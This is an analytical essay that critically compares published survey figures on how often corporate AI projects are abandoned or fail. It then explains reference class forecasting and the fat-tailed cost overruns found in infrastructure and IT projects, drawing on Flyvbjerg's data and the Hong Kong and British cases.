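S&P Global's *Generative AI shows rapid growth but yields mixed results* (2025) gives the best-documented figure. In October and November 2024, its researchers surveyed 1,006 mid-level and senior professionals in North America and Europe. They asked those whose organisations had AI in production or in proof of concept (a small test of whether an idea works) what percentage of proof-of-concept AI projects their organisation abandons before production. The average answer was 46%. The share of companies where the answer was more than half rose to 42%, from 17% a year earlier.

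The 42% is the share of companies that abandoned most of their AI projects, although people often quote it as the share of projects that fail. The increase from 17% may also exaggerate how much abandonment grew. If four in ten companies go from abandoning 45% of their projects to abandoning 55%, the share of companies that abandon most of their projects rises by 40 percentage points, but the average share of projects abandoned rises by only four.

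The 46% gives every company equal weight, so it can differ from the share of all projects that are scrapped. If one company scraps one of its two projects and another scraps 80 of 100, the average company scraps 65%, but together they scrap 79% of their projects. The answers are also estimates by people who may not know about every project, and the question sets no time limit.

Companies that abandon many AI projects can still benefit from AI. In the same survey, 76% of organisations reported that generative AI had a positive effect on revenue growth, down from 81%. When S&P Global (2025) first published the results that May, it suggested that companies were abandoning more projects because they were rushing to adopt the technology.

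Other surveys count use cases, which are particular jobs for AI, such as sorting invoices. ISG's *State of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) found that 31% of companies' priority use cases were in full production, about twice the share in its 2024 study. A 2024 failure rate that counted every unlaunched use case as a failure might have included some that launched within a year.

Gartner (2026) surveyed 782 leaders of IT infrastructure and operations in November and December 2025. They reported that 28% of AI use cases in their area fully succeed and meet expectations for return on investment, while 20% fail outright. The other 52% fall in between, so the failure rate is 20% if it counts only outright failures and 72% if it counts every use case that falls short of full success.

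Gartner publishes predictions as well as surveys. Gartner (2024) predicted in July 2024 that companies would abandon at least 30% of generative AI projects after proof of concept by the end of 2025. Gartner's undated page *Why 50% of GenAI Projects Fail* puts the actual share at 50% or more "by the end of last year". If that means 2025, the prediction came true by a wide margin. But Gartner gives no sample or count for the 50%, and the page lists the same four causes as the prediction, in the same words. S&P Global's 46% makes the outcome plausible, though its question covered AI projects of every kind. The prediction was also easy to get right, since any share of 30% or more would fulfil it.

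In June 2025 Gartner predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027. Nobody can check that forecast yet, so it shouldn't appear in a list of measured failure rates.

### Financial returns by company

Surveys of chief executives mostly ask whether AI has improved the finances of the whole company. PwC's *CEO confidence in revenue outlook hits five-year low* (2026) covers 4,454 chief executives in 95 countries, surveyed between September and November 2025. Of these, 56% said AI had neither raised revenue nor lowered costs over the previous 12 months, 12% reported both benefits, and the rest reported one. In the full survey, PwC (2026) also found that 22% had seen costs rise because of AI.

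Search Engine Journal's *56% Of CEOs Report No Revenue Gains From AI* adds that PwC counted only changes of 2% or more. At a company with costs of $1 billion, AI would have to save $20 million to be counted. If the retailer were that size and its agent saved $2 million a year for an outlay of $500,000, the project would be excellent, but the retailer could still be among the 56%.

Results published since July 2026 don't show a clear improvement. PwC (2026) resurveyed 351 of the same chief executives in May and June. Of these, 18% reported only lower costs, 4% only higher revenue, 9% both and 69% neither. The rise from 56% reporting neither may not be real, because PwC weighted the earlier figures by the size of each country's economy, and it describes the overall picture as little changed. But about half of the chief executives reported a different effect than they had eight months earlier.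 Either the benefits of AI come and go quickly or chief executives find them hard to judge. In both cases, a single report of no benefit is weak evidence that a company's AI has failed permanently.

McKinsey's survey, by Tinkoff and colleagues, had 1,719 respondents in May and June 2026. Only 37% attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to AI. That was about the same as in 2025, although the share whose organisations were scaling AI across the enterprise rose from 38% to 44%. Yet 80% said AI had made them personally more productive, and some who saw no effect on overall profit reported savings or extra revenue in particular departments.

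BCG's *The Widening AI Value Gap* (Apotheker, Beauchene and colleagues, 2025) reports that 60% of companies get no material value from AI and only 5% get it at scale. BCG based these percentages on an AI maturity score. It asked 1,250 senior executives to rate their companies on 41 capabilities and converted the ratings into a score out of 100. The 60% are companies that scored 50 or less, and the 5% are those that scored above 75. The lower group includes companies that had barely tried AI and so had few projects that could fail.

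Then in July 2026, Seppä, Berthion and colleagues (2026) reported in *CEOs Are Starting to See Value from AI. Now Comes Execution* that nearly nine in ten chief executives saw some cost or revenue benefit "in targeted areas". AI may have improved, but the question had also become much easier to answer yes to. The sample was also different, with 152 chief executives, all at companies with revenue of at least $500 million, according to BCG's announcement.

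NANDA's 5%, BCG's 5% and McKinsey's 6% measure different things. NANDA counted organisations with a successful custom tool, and BCG counted companies above a line on its own scale. McKinsey's 6% are "high performers", respondents who attribute at least 5% of operating profit to AI and call its value significant. Each group would have been larger or smaller with a different threshold, so the similarity of the figures is probably a coincidence.

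Many companies also can't tell whether their AI projects are profitable. Only 14% of the chief executives in BCG's 2026 survey had defined how every AI initiative should affect profit. In a Gartner (2026) survey of 1,303 respondents between January and April, about 11% of organisations didn't know what the respondent's department had spent on AI in 2025. Only 22% of organisations had scaled AI across several business units or become "AI-first". Gartner also asked about returns, but TechInformed notes that its public release doesn't define the minimum for a positive return.

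S&P Global, ISG, Gartner, PwC, McKinsey and BCG all sell research or advice to companies like those they survey. A high failure rate suggests that clients need help, and a small group of successful companies suggests that help works. The table shows what each main figure counts.

| Figure | What it counts | Sample | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND: over 80% | Failed AI projects, with no definition | None of its own | None |
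| MIT NANDA: 95% | Organisations without a successful custom AI tool, including those that never tried one | Probably 52 organisations | Six months, according to Wiblin |
| S&P Global: 46% | Share of proofs of concept that the average company abandons before production | 1,006 professionals, late 2024 | None |
| S&P Global: 42% | Companies that abandon more than half of their proofs of concept | The same | None |
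| ISG: 69% | Priority use cases not yet in full production | Use cases in its 2025 study | None |
| Gartner: 20% | IT infrastructure use cases that fail outright | 782 IT leaders, late 2025 | None |
| Gartner: at least 30% | A prediction of generative AI projects that companies would abandon after proof of concept | None | To the end of 2025 |
| PwC: 56% | Companies with neither higher revenue nor lower costs from AI | 4,454 chief executives, late 2025 | 12 months |
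| PwC: 69% | The same | 351 chief executives, mid-2026 | None stated |
| Tinkoff and colleagues: 63% | Respondents who attribute no operating profit to AI | 1,719 people, mid-2026 | None stated |
| Apotheker and colleagues: 60% | Companies that score 50 or less out of 100 for AI maturity | 1,250 executives, 2025 | None |

### Cheap pilots and expensive rollouts

A company can have a high cancellation rate because it tests its ideas properly. Suppose three ideas in ten work, and a full rollout costs $1 million and brings in $3 million if the system works and nothing if it doesn't. A company that rolls out ten ideas without testing them cancels none, but it loses $1 million because it spends $10 million and gets back $9 million.

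Another company first runs a $50,000 pilot of each idea. If the pilot results correctly identify the three good ones, the company spends $3.5 million in total and gets back $9 million, for a profit of $5.5 million, while scrapping 70% of its projects. Pilot results are sometimes wrong, but even if one bad idea gets through to a full rollout, the company still makes $4.5 million.

When pilots get cheaper, companies can justify testing ideas that are less likely to work, so they should expect to abandon more of them. For an idea that would earn $2 million after rollout costs if it worked, a $500,000 pilot is worth running only when the chance of success is at least 25%. At $50,000, a 2.5% chance is enough. AI coding tools have made prototypes much cheaper to build, which could explain part of the increase S&P Global found, although the survey can't separate this from the effects of haste.

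A company may have a low cancellation rate because it doesn't stop weak projects. In PwC's full survey, only one chief executive in four agreed to a large extent that their company routinely stops underperforming research and development projects. In the portfolio of 100 pilots, the 30 still running in December may include several that the company should have ended in June.

Companies also cancel good projects. Gartner describes companies shutting down systems that worked and helped their users because running them for thousands of people cost far more than the trial had suggested. In S&P Global's survey, a fifth of respondents said a shortage of cybersecurity skills had caused a project to fail or be cancelled. To tell sensible cancellations from wasteful ones, a company would have to record why it stopped each pilot and how much it had spent by then.

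Failure after a full rollout is different because the company has by then trained its staff, changed its procedures and perhaps cut jobs, as Commonwealth Bank planned to do after launching its voice bot. If the companies in the example withdraw three of their 30 launched systems the following year, the failure rate after launch is 10%. A board deciding whether to dismiss its customer service staff needs this rate, but none of the published figures measures it. S&P Global's 46% covers only projects that never launched. Gartner's 20% might include some withdrawn systems, but it doesn't separate them from failed trials.

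### The comparison with large IT projects

Goedecke argues that even if 95% of corporate AI projects fail, the rate may be weak evidence about AI itself, because other IT projects also fail often. He quotes failure rates from 61% for IT projects in general to 98% for large, complex ones. He would put AI projects in the second group because the technology is new and engineers haven't yet agreed on how best to build even a chatbot. He writes that people don't conclude databases are hype when a database project fails, and that they should judge AI the same way.

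Goedecke is right that a failure rate needs something to compare it with. But both the 61% and the 98% come from the CHAOS report, a 2015 study of IT projects that counted a project as successful if it finished in a reasonable time, stayed within budget and satisfied its users. Goedecke considers this close enough to NANDA's definition. Yet an ordering system that meets all three criteria but has no marked effect on productivity or profit would count as a success in the CHAOS report and a failure in NANDA's. The two reports would also disagree about a pricing tool that arrives a year late at twice the cost and then raises profits for a decade, which only NANDA's would count as a success.

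The two reports also start counting at different points. NANDA's 95% includes organisations that never looked into custom AI, and Goedecke leaves them out to get about 92%. His figure still counts a company that looked at a tool and decided against it as a failure. Among organisations that ran a pilot, the failure rate was 75%, compared with 61% for IT projects in general and 98% for large, complex ones. The sample had only about ten pilots, so the true rate could be anywhere from 35% to 93%. That range is too wide to tell whether AI projects do better or worse than IT projects in general.

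Timing also weakens the comparison. According to Goedecke, the average private-sector IT project takes 2.4 years, but in 2025 most companies had probably been working with useful language models for only about 18 months. Many of the projects NANDA counted as failures may therefore have been unfinished. This supports his doubts about the 95% figure, but it also undermines his conclusion that almost all internal AI projects at large companies fail.

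A fairer test would compare AI projects with other IT projects of similar budget at the same companies, judging each by the same definition of success and at the same length of time after it was funded. Until someone does this, Goedecke's argument is a good reason not to blame AI for a high failure rate, but it doesn't show that AI projects fail as often as other IT projects.

### Choosing a base rate

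S&P Global's 46% is the best starting point for a board that wants to know how often companies drop an AI idea between proof of concept and production. The figure dates from late 2024, before today's agents existed. The retailer would also have to adjust it because its own pilot has already gone well. Suppose 60 of 100 pilots go well, and companies abandon 10 of those and 36 of the other 40. The overall abandonment rate is 46%, but the rate for pilots that went well is about 17%. S&P Global didn't publish such a breakdown, so the size of the adjustment is a guess.

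Gartner's 28% could serve as a base rate for an IT infrastructure use case that has to meet its expected return, though applying it to customer service would be a stretch. PwC's and McKinsey's figures are better suited to promises about the whole company. If the chief executive tells investors that AI will visibly improve next year's results, the board should know that between 56% and 69% of respondents in these surveys reported no such effect. Those percentages are little help in predicting whether the retailer's agent will succeed, because it could do so without changing the company's total costs by 2%.

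The other figures shouldn't serve as base rates for a project. RAND's 80% isn't based on its own data, BCG's 60% describes companies' AI maturity, and Gartner's 30% is a forecast. NANDA's 95% includes organisations that never ran a pilot. Excluding them gives 75%, but that figure comes from too few cases.

The chief operating officer also promised a date, and none of these rates measures how long the successful projects took. The closest evidence is NANDA's finding that large companies needed nine months or more to get from pilot to full implementation. It suggests that six months is too short, but it comes from the same small set of interviews and doesn't show how much the times varied. To judge the officer's forecast, the board would need to know when similar projects started and when, if ever, they launched.

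## How reference class forecasting works

Reference class forecasting turns records of when similar projects started and finished into a date or a budget that a board can use. The idea comes from Kahneman and Tversky, whose 1977 report on intuitive prediction appeared as a paper in 1979. They advised forecasters to move a plan-based estimate towards the average result of similar cases, and to widen the range around it towards the range of results in those cases. An officer who expected "five to seven months" would usually end up with a later date and a much wider range.

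Flyvbjerg turned this advice into a routine for government offices. In 2003 the British Treasury told departments to correct their cost and time estimates for optimism, using data from past projects. The Department for Transport appointed Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi to calculate cost corrections for transport projects. In 2004 it began requiring local authorities to use these corrections when they applied for funding. By then Flyvbjerg had reviewed several hundred transport forecasts and had not found one that used the method.

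### The three steps

Planners first choose the reference class, which has to be large enough for meaningful statistics and narrow enough for a fair comparison. They then establish how the outcomes in that class varied. For cost, they usually measure the overrun, which is the inflation-adjusted difference between actual and estimated cost, divided by estimated cost. Finally, they place their own project in that distribution. Unless they have strong evidence that they estimate better or worse than their predecessors, they assume their project faces the same risk of overrun.

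For British transport, Flyvbjerg put roads, railways, and bridges and tunnels in separate classes, after tests suggested that the projects within each had similar risks. The road class contained 172 projects, of which 80% overran by 32% or less. A planner who estimates a motorway at £100 million and wants an 80% chance of staying within budget should therefore ask for £132 million. She doesn't need to predict specific problems, such as wet ground or a bankrupt contractor, because the past overruns already include their effects.

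The 32% is the uplift. If a funder accepts a risk *r* that the project will exceed its budget, then:

U(r) = the smallest overrun that a share of at least 1 − r of past projects did not exceed

budget = estimate × (1 + U(r))

For the motorway, r is 0.2, so the planner looks for the overrun that 80% of past road projects did not exceed. The same formula works for time if the planner uses schedule overruns.

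A standard uplift is cruder than the correction Kahneman and Tversky proposed, because it adds the same percentage to every estimate in a class. If two engineers estimate the same railway at £3 billion and £4 billion, an uplift of 40% turns their figures into £4.2 billion and £5.6 billion. A board that picks the lower figure could still find that the railway costs more.

### How much risk to accept

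Flyvbjerg's example is a railway that planners estimate will cost £4 billion. The table adds the 20% level, using the uplift from the British guidance.

| Accepted risk of overrun | Uplift | Extra money | Total budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (P50) | 40% | £1.6 billion | £5.6 billion |
| 20% (P80) | 57% | £2.3 billion | £6.3 billion |
| 10% (P90) | 68% | £2.7 billion | £6.7 billion |

A city building its only railway has good reason to choose P80 or P90 if it cannot raise more money halfway through. A ministry that funds many railways can use P50, because savings on some lines can pay for overruns on others. Suppose the ministry plans ten £4 billion lines. At P90 it would set aside £27 billion on top of the estimates. The average rail overrun in Flyvbjerg's data is about 45%, so the ten lines should need about £18 billion extra. The other £9 billion would probably sit unused when it could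 have paid for something else.

P50 would give the ministry £16 billion, which is slightly too little. P50 is the middle result, but the total cost of a large portfolio depends on the average, which a few very large overruns can raise. For roads, the average overrun is about 20%, while the P50 uplift is 15%. A funder with many projects should therefore check the average too.

### Roadworks in Hong Kong

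In 2012 Hong Kong's Development Bureau commissioned a trial of the method on major roadworks. Flyvbjerg, Hon and Fok (2016) describe the results in *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's major roadworks projects*. Hon was the government's permanent secretary for works, and Fok was a director at the consultancy Advisian.

The researchers collected data on the 25 most recently completed road projects that had cost more than HK$100 million. Each had passed through three stages. At Category C the government broadly accepts a project, at Category B it earmarks money and pays for design work, and at Category A the legislature's finance committee has approved the budget and construction can go out to tender. Officials recorded a new estimate at each stage, so the researchers could see how the forecasts improved as a project progressed.

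The researchers converted all costs in the records to the same year's prices, and where no yearly spending record survived, they assumed a typical pattern. They removed the contingencies that officials had added to their estimates, so that the uplift wouldn't cover the same risks a second time. They also left out projects that began before 1993. The government started making officials list and price each project's risks that year, and later estimates seemed more accurate.

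That left 18 projects with a usable cost estimate at Category C. Their overruns, from lowest to highest, were −52%, −47%, −37%, −33%, −32%, −7%, 1%, 1%, 14%, 18%, 29%, 31%, 32%, 43%, 47%, 52%, 62% and 68%.

Counting along this list gives the uplift. For a 20% risk, at least 80% of the 18 projects must be at or below the uplift. That means 15 projects, and the fifteenth figure is 47%. For a 50% risk, the uplift is the ninth figure, 14%. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors read their uplifts from a smoothed curve and got 44% and 13%.

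| Stage | Cost, P50 | Cost, P80 | Time, P50 | Time, P80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category C | +13% | +44% | +26% | +75% |
| Category B | +7% | +34% | +22% | +53% |
| Category A | −1% | +14% | +8% | +26% |

If officials at Category C expect a road to cost HK$1 billion and open in eight years, they should allow HK$1.44 billion and 14 years to have an 80% chance of meeting each limit. The time forecasts were much less accurate than the cost forecasts. The projects typically spent more than half of their time on design, consultation and other work before construction began.

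The researchers checked the uplifts by leaving out one project at a time, recalculating from the other 17, and asking whether the new uplift would have covered the missing project. The P50 uplift covered 9 of the 18 and the P80 uplift covered 14, which they took as a sign that the class was robust. But the arithmetic makes this result almost inevitable. If the missing project has one of the nine smallest overruns, the median of the other 17 is higher than its overrun, and if it has one of the nine largest, the median is lower. The P50 uplift would therefore cover nine projects whatever the overruns were, and similar reasoning shows that the P80 uplift had to cover 13 or 14. A real test would apply the uplifts to roads that the government approved later.

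Eighteen projects are also too few to estimate a P80 precisely. If they were a random sample of such roads, the true P80 uplift could plausibly be from about 29% to 68%.

### Tests against other methods

The usual alternative to an uplift is a contingency, often a flat 10% of the estimated cost, according to *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals*. More careful planners use Monte Carlo simulation. They assign a range to each part of the project, and a computer simulates the project thousands of times with random values from those ranges. Much of the resulting distribution rests on the planners' own assumptions, even though it looks like a distribution of past outcomes.

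In *Reference class forecasting*, Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues reviewed 61 articles on the method. They found substantial evidence that it makes cost estimates more accurate, though several studies found no benefit or mixed results. One of the four reviewers has published with Flyvbjerg, and another has criticised the method in print.

*Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) compared the method with Monte Carlo simulation and with earned value management, which predicts the final cost from the work done and money spent so far. Reference class forecasting performed best for both cost and time, although according to Cantarelli and colleagues the comparison used data from a single construction project. Batselier and Vanhoucke tried four reference classes, ranging from construction projects in general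 to office finishing works, and the method outperformed the others only when the class closely resembled the project. It also scored well on stability, but that is to be expected of a forecast that is made once and never updated.

Larger studies in the review reached varied conclusions. For 420 public buildings in Turkey, uplifts gave the most accurate forecasts before the design stage, while statistical models that used details of the building were more accurate afterwards. A study of 110 Icelandic transport projects found little reason to switch to the method, because the road administration's existing forecasts were already fairly accurate. Among 57 hydropower projects that the World Bank financed, the method would have stopped some bad dams but also some that turned out to be worth building.

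Most of these studies apply uplifts to projects that have already finished. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) instead examines budgets that British officials set using the method. The 39 transport projects in the study, approved after 2003 and completed before 2019, exceeded their budgets by 5% on average, compared with 38% in an earlier Treasury study.

Park's comparison probably exaggerates the improvement. The Treasury study covered large public projects in general, while 35 of Park's 39 projects were roads, which tend to overrun less. Suppose a road estimated at £100 million costs £120 million, a typical overrun from before the reform. With the P50 uplift of 15%, its budget would have been £115 million and its overrun about 4%. So Park's 5% is roughly what you would expect if roads cost as much as before and only the budgets changed. That is still a success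 for a forecasting method, but it doesn't mean the projects became cheaper or better run. Park also had no data on cancelled projects.

Park's second comparison was with 68 American projects, whose planners used Monte Carlo simulation.

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Promised share of projects within budget | 50% | 70% |
| Actual share within budget | 62% | 53% |
| Average overrun | 5% | 8% |
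| Standard deviation of overruns | 40 points | 27 points |

American budgets were clearly less safe than promised. British budgets were safer than promised, though with only 39 projects the difference could be due to chance. The two countries also run their projects differently, so the forecasting method may not explain the whole gap. In the last row, British overruns varied more than American ones, and one project cost 176% more than its budget. An uplift adds the same percentage to every estimate, so, like the reminder in Buehler's student experiment, it can correct the average without making individual forecasts much more precise.

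Themsen (2019), in *The Processes of Public Megaproject Cost Estimation*, reached the opposite conclusion from Park. Themsen followed one multibillion-kroner public project in Denmark over several years and found that reference class forecasting did not make its cost estimates more accurate. According to Themsen, the people who produce an estimate have their own interests, which influence both the original and corrected figures. A single case can't show how often this happens, but it is a reason to ask who carries out the three steps.

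Flyvbjerg promotes the method, and governments have commissioned uplifts from him, so his favourable reports deserve some caution. The Hong Kong paper quotes Kahneman as calling Flyvbjerg's version "the single most important piece of advice" for making forecasts more accurate, but Flyvbjerg had used the same words in 2006 to praise Kahneman and Tversky's advice. He did not co-write the evaluations by Batselier and Vanhoucke, Park or Themsen. Nearly all the evidence comes from construction and engineering, and a 2017 review cited by Cantarelli and colleagues found no statistically validated research on the method's effectiveness in other fields.

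### Every project belongs to many classes

In 2004 the engineering firm Arup used the British uplifts to review the budget for an Edinburgh tram line, the first recorded use of the method. The promoters had added 25% for risk to a base cost of £255 million, for a total of about £320 million. Arup instead applied the P80 uplift for rail, 57%, and got £400 million. The rail class included metros and high-speed lines as well as trams. Trams also run along streets, and if Arup had treated the line as a road project, the uplift of 32% would have given £337 million, close to the promoters' figure.

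A project belongs to many classes at once, their records differ, and the data can't determine which one is right. Philosophers of probability call this the reference class problem. For example, the British guidance counts a guided bus as a road project if it runs on wheels and as a rail project if it runs on tracks, and the P80 uplift is 32% for road and 57% for rail.

Narrowing the class makes the projects more alike but leaves fewer of them. Flyvbjerg's rail overruns have a standard deviation of about 38 percentage points. With 58 projects, a planner knows the average to within about 10 points. With only five tram projects, the margin would be about 34 points if their overruns varied as much. For *Practical application of reference class forecasting for cost and time estimations* (2021), Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam interviewed 76 project managers about what makes projects similar and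 tested the answers on 52 projects. Forecasts became more accurate when the projects shared more properties, but the smaller classes made the results less reliable.

Sometimes no past projects are similar enough to make a good reference class. Locatelli (2018), in *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?*, says the method can't be applied to nuclear plants whose designs differ radically from earlier ones. Where the differences are smaller, he suggests comparing construction times, which don't need adjusting for inflation or exchange rates. Flyvbjerg also accepts that it is harder to find a class for new technologies. He argues that the method helps most with projects that are new to the organisation but familiar elsewhere, such as a city's first metro.

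The problem is less damaging if a planner calculates the uplift for several reasonable classes. For the guided bus, both 32% and 57% are far above the usual 10% contingency, so the planner knows that 10% is too low without deciding which class is right. Another option is to give more weight to the most similar projects. In an experiment by Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, this produced better forecasts than regression models. However, someone has to judge how similar the projects are, and optimism can bias that judgement.

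### Flattering classes and low first estimates

A promoter who wants approval can choose the class with the smallest overruns, or argue that the project is better than the rest of its class. Flyvbjerg and colleagues warn that such adjustments can bring back the original bias, and would allow them only with strong evidence. Arup found no such evidence for the Edinburgh tram. It thought the uplift might even be too small, because the tram was at an earlier stage than the projects in the class had been when their budgets were set.

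Promoters can also lower the first estimate. If they want a railway to appear to cost £4 billion and know officials will add 57%, they can submit £2.55 billion. The method would eventually correct for this, because the railway's large overrun would join the reference class and raise the uplift for later projects. But the higher uplift would also inflate honest planners' estimates, and promoters might respond by cutting theirs further.

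Flyvbjerg sees little potential for the method where people misstate costs deliberately, unless they face penalties for bad forecasts. Kahneman was more hopeful, and told Park that the method could also reduce deliberate bias if an independent agency did the checking. Cantarelli and colleagues likewise recommend that someone other than those who produced the estimate apply the uplift. It would also help to write down the rules for choosing the class before anyone looks at the overruns.

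### Money that gets spent because it is there

If a project has £132 million, its managers may find ways to spend all of it. The forecast would then look accurate partly because it had raised the cost. Flyvbjerg accepts this risk and recommends tight contracts and continued cost control.

The Hong Kong researchers suggest dividing the reserve. A contract manager could spend an extra 10% without asking, the project manager could release another 10%, and the department would hold a further 20% centrally for all its projects. They saw no strong sign that Hong Kong's managers spent all the money available to them, since half of the projects spent less than their Category C budgets. In Britain, a transport official told the researchers in 2012 that the uplifts had become too high compared with actual costs, which also suggests that managers weren't spending everything. But Cantarelli and colleagues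 call for research that follows projects after they receive an uplift, because little is known about how the extra money affects them.

If the data support adding 57% to a project's budget and politicians compromise on 20%, the project may get enough money to encourage spending on extras but not enough to cover its likely overrun.

### How much, but not why

A city can't learn from a 57% uplift which part of its railway will go wrong or how to prevent it. Critics such as the construction researcher Peter Love attribute many overruns to changes in what the client wants and to the complexity of the work, and only partly to bias. If past railways overran mainly because clients kept adding stations, the uplift may be too high for a city that has fixed its design by law.

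Flyvbjerg argues that planners can know how large a reserve they need without knowing what they will spend it on. Listing the possible causes of an overrun doesn't guarantee a better figure. *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2019) describes a water tunnel at Niagara that Ontario Power Generation approved in 2004 at C$985 million. After a detailed risk analysis, the company allowed C$96 million and 36 weeks for problems with the tunnelling contract, which was supposed to make it 90% certain of having enough. The tunnel cost about C$1.5 billion and opened 42 months late. One in ten such forecasts should fail, but missing by that much suggests that the assumed ranges were far too narrow.

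Planners can combine the two approaches by starting from the reference class and adjusting for what they know about their own project. In simulated decisions, the statistician Robert Bordley found that this combination had smaller errors than either forecast alone. However, Cantarelli and colleagues point out that nobody has a sound way to calculate how far a given precaution should lower the uplift. For the railway with the fixed design, the best evidence would be the overruns of earlier railways whose clients had also fixed the design, but there may be only three or four.

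## Cost and schedule overruns in megaprojects and IT projects

Reference class forecasting needs records of finished projects, and Flyvbjerg's team has the largest collection. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) uses it to compare 11,011 projects of 23 types in 126 countries, most of them finished this century. The paper measures inflation-adjusted cost overruns from the final investment decision, when the owner commits to building. The table shows 11 of the 23 types.

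| Project type | Projects | Average cost overrun | Share more than 50% over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
| Electricity transmission | 50 | 8% | 4% |
| Wind power | 84 | 12% | 7% |
| Pipelines | 437 | 14% | 10% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 15% | 10% |
| Rail | 372 | 39% | 27% |
| IT | 5,360 | 73% | 18% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 300 | 75% | 37% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |
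| Olympic Games | 21 | 157% | 76% |
| Nuclear waste storage | 25 | 233% | 52% |

The last two averages are rough because they come from few projects. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024* (2024), which uses an earlier version of the database, reports that none of 23 Games stayed within budget and suggests that the fixed deadline may be one reason. A railway that falls behind schedule can open a year late, but the organisers of the Games have to spend more to finish on time. By comparison, 61% of solar projects finished on or under budget.

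IT has the fifth-highest average cost overrun of the 23 project types, yet only 18% of IT projects go more than 50% over budget, a smaller share than for railways, tunnels or bridges. So a few IT projects must have very large overruns. If the other 82% averaged no overrun, the 18% must have cost about five times their budgets on average.

Delays follow a similar order to cost overruns. In their 2019 report on the Muskrat Falls dam in Canada, Flyvbjerg and Budzier found that solar projects had no delay on average, while transmission lines took 8% longer than planned, roads 20%, hydroelectric dams 42%, railways 48% and nuclear plants 65%. Wind farms were an exception, staying fairly close to budget but running 22% late.

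### Why averages mislead

The 2019 report puts the average cost overrun for the 269 hydroelectric dams with cost data at 96%, but the median at 32%. One dam, Visegrad, overran by 5,142%, and without it the average would be 77%.

Statisticians say that data like these have a fat tail, meaning that extreme results are far more common than under a normal curve. An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose the chance that a project costs more than *x* times its estimate is:

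P(cost > x) = x^−1.5, for x of 1 or more

This is a power law with an exponent of 1.5. Each time *x* becomes ten times larger, the chance of exceeding it falls by a factor of about 32. The median cost is 1.59 times the estimate, because 1.59^−1.5 is one half. The average is 1.5 ÷ (1.5 − 1), or 3 times the estimate. Only 3.2% of projects cost more than ten times their estimates, but if all estimates are the same size, those projects account for almost a third of total spending.

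Suppose a company looks up its last ten projects. There is a 73% chance that none of them cost more than ten times its estimate, and in that case their costs will typically average about 2.1 times the estimates. The company will then budget for 2.1 times its estimate when it should budget for 3, because ten projects, even accurately recorded, are usually too few to include one of the extreme overruns that make up so much of the cost. With 100 projects, the chance of seeing none falls to 4%.

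The company may also save more by limiting its worst overruns than by improving ordinary projects. If the half of its projects with the smallest overruns came in exactly on budget, the average cost would fall only from 3 to 2.9 times the estimate. If it instead stopped every project that reached five times its estimate, the average would fall to 2.1. But it would abandon 9% of its projects and lose whatever they would have delivered, so stopping them is worthwhile only if they aren't worth their extra cost.

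### The tail of IT costs

*Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) found an average cost overrun of 27% in 1,471 IT projects. One in six overran by 200% on average, so the rest averaged about 8% under budget. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) used a larger sample and put the average overrun at 80%. Overruns in that sample hadn't changed significantly between 2002 and 2014, so the higher average doesn't show that IT projects got worse. When overruns have a fat tail, the average can differ greatly from one sample to another.

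The 2022 study covers 5,392 projects. The researchers asked 367 firms for records, and 29 agreed. Some of these were suppliers with many clients, so the data cover 872 firms. The data also cover 104 US government agencies, whose records the researchers got through freedom of information requests. For 4,677 projects they had both the actual cost and the estimate in the final business case. The median project finished on budget, and underruns were about as common as overruns.

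The largest overrun was on a small job to customise workflow software, which had a budget of $1,500 and cost $425,000, about 280 times as much. The private-sector average of 40% counts every project equally, whatever its size, so this one job adds about 16 percentage points to it.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that a power law best fitted the tail when it started at twice the estimate, which left 495 projects. They estimated the exponent from these projects, then repeated the whole procedure on 5,000 random resamples to see how much the answer varied. The data did not differ significantly from a power law, and a lognormal curve, the usual alternative, fitted worse.

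The paper gives the exponent as 2.3, but that number describes the height of the curve at each cost. The exponent for the chance of exceeding a cost is one lower, 1.3, which makes it comparable to the 1.5 in the invented example:

P(cost > x, if it is already above 2) = (x ÷ 2)^−1.3

This formula implies that among IT projects that cost more than double their estimates, 41% cost more than four times the estimate and 12% more than ten times. Delays were less extreme, with an equivalent exponent of 2.3 for the 962 projects with schedule data. Among projects that took over 8% longer than planned, the fitted curve implies that 24% took more than twice the planned time and 3% more than five times.

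A power law with an exponent of 1 or less has no finite average, and the average of a sample tends to keep growing as the sample does. The main estimate of 1.3 is above that limit, but it fell below 1 when the researchers fitted only the most extreme overruns. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (2025) reports an exponent of 1 or less for IT projects but for none of the other 22 types. No company can spend an infinite amount, and most would cancel a project long before it cost 280 times a large budget, so the finding is better read as a warning not to rely on the average of past IT projects.

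### How one fault spreads

Flyvbjerg and his co-authors think IT overruns have a fat tail because the parts of a system depend on one another. In *Double Whammy*, Budzier and Flyvbjerg describe how the clothing company Levi Strauss replaced its patchwork of computer systems, a project that analysts expected to cost $5 million before consulting fees. During the project, Walmart, a major customer, required Levi's to connect the old systems to Walmart's. When the new system went live in the United States in 2008, three distribution centres stopped working for a week, and Levi's reported a $192.5 million hit to its quarterly results. Cost overruns include only spending on the project, so most of that loss wouldn't appear in the data.

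The 2022 study simulated a system of 300 components that each cost one unit to build. About half had no links to other components. Most of the rest could affect between one and five others, but one could affect 25 and another 75. In each run, the computer picked a component at random, raised its cost by a random amount, and added the same amount to the cost of every component linked to it, then to the components linked to those.

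If the fault adds 60 units and hits a component with no links, the project costs 360 units instead of 300, a 20% overrun. If it hits the component with 75 links, at least 76 components each cost 60 units more, and the project costs at least 4,860 units, more than 16 times its budget. Over 5,000 runs, the largest overruns roughly followed a power law with an exponent of 1.5, close to the 1.3 for real projects.

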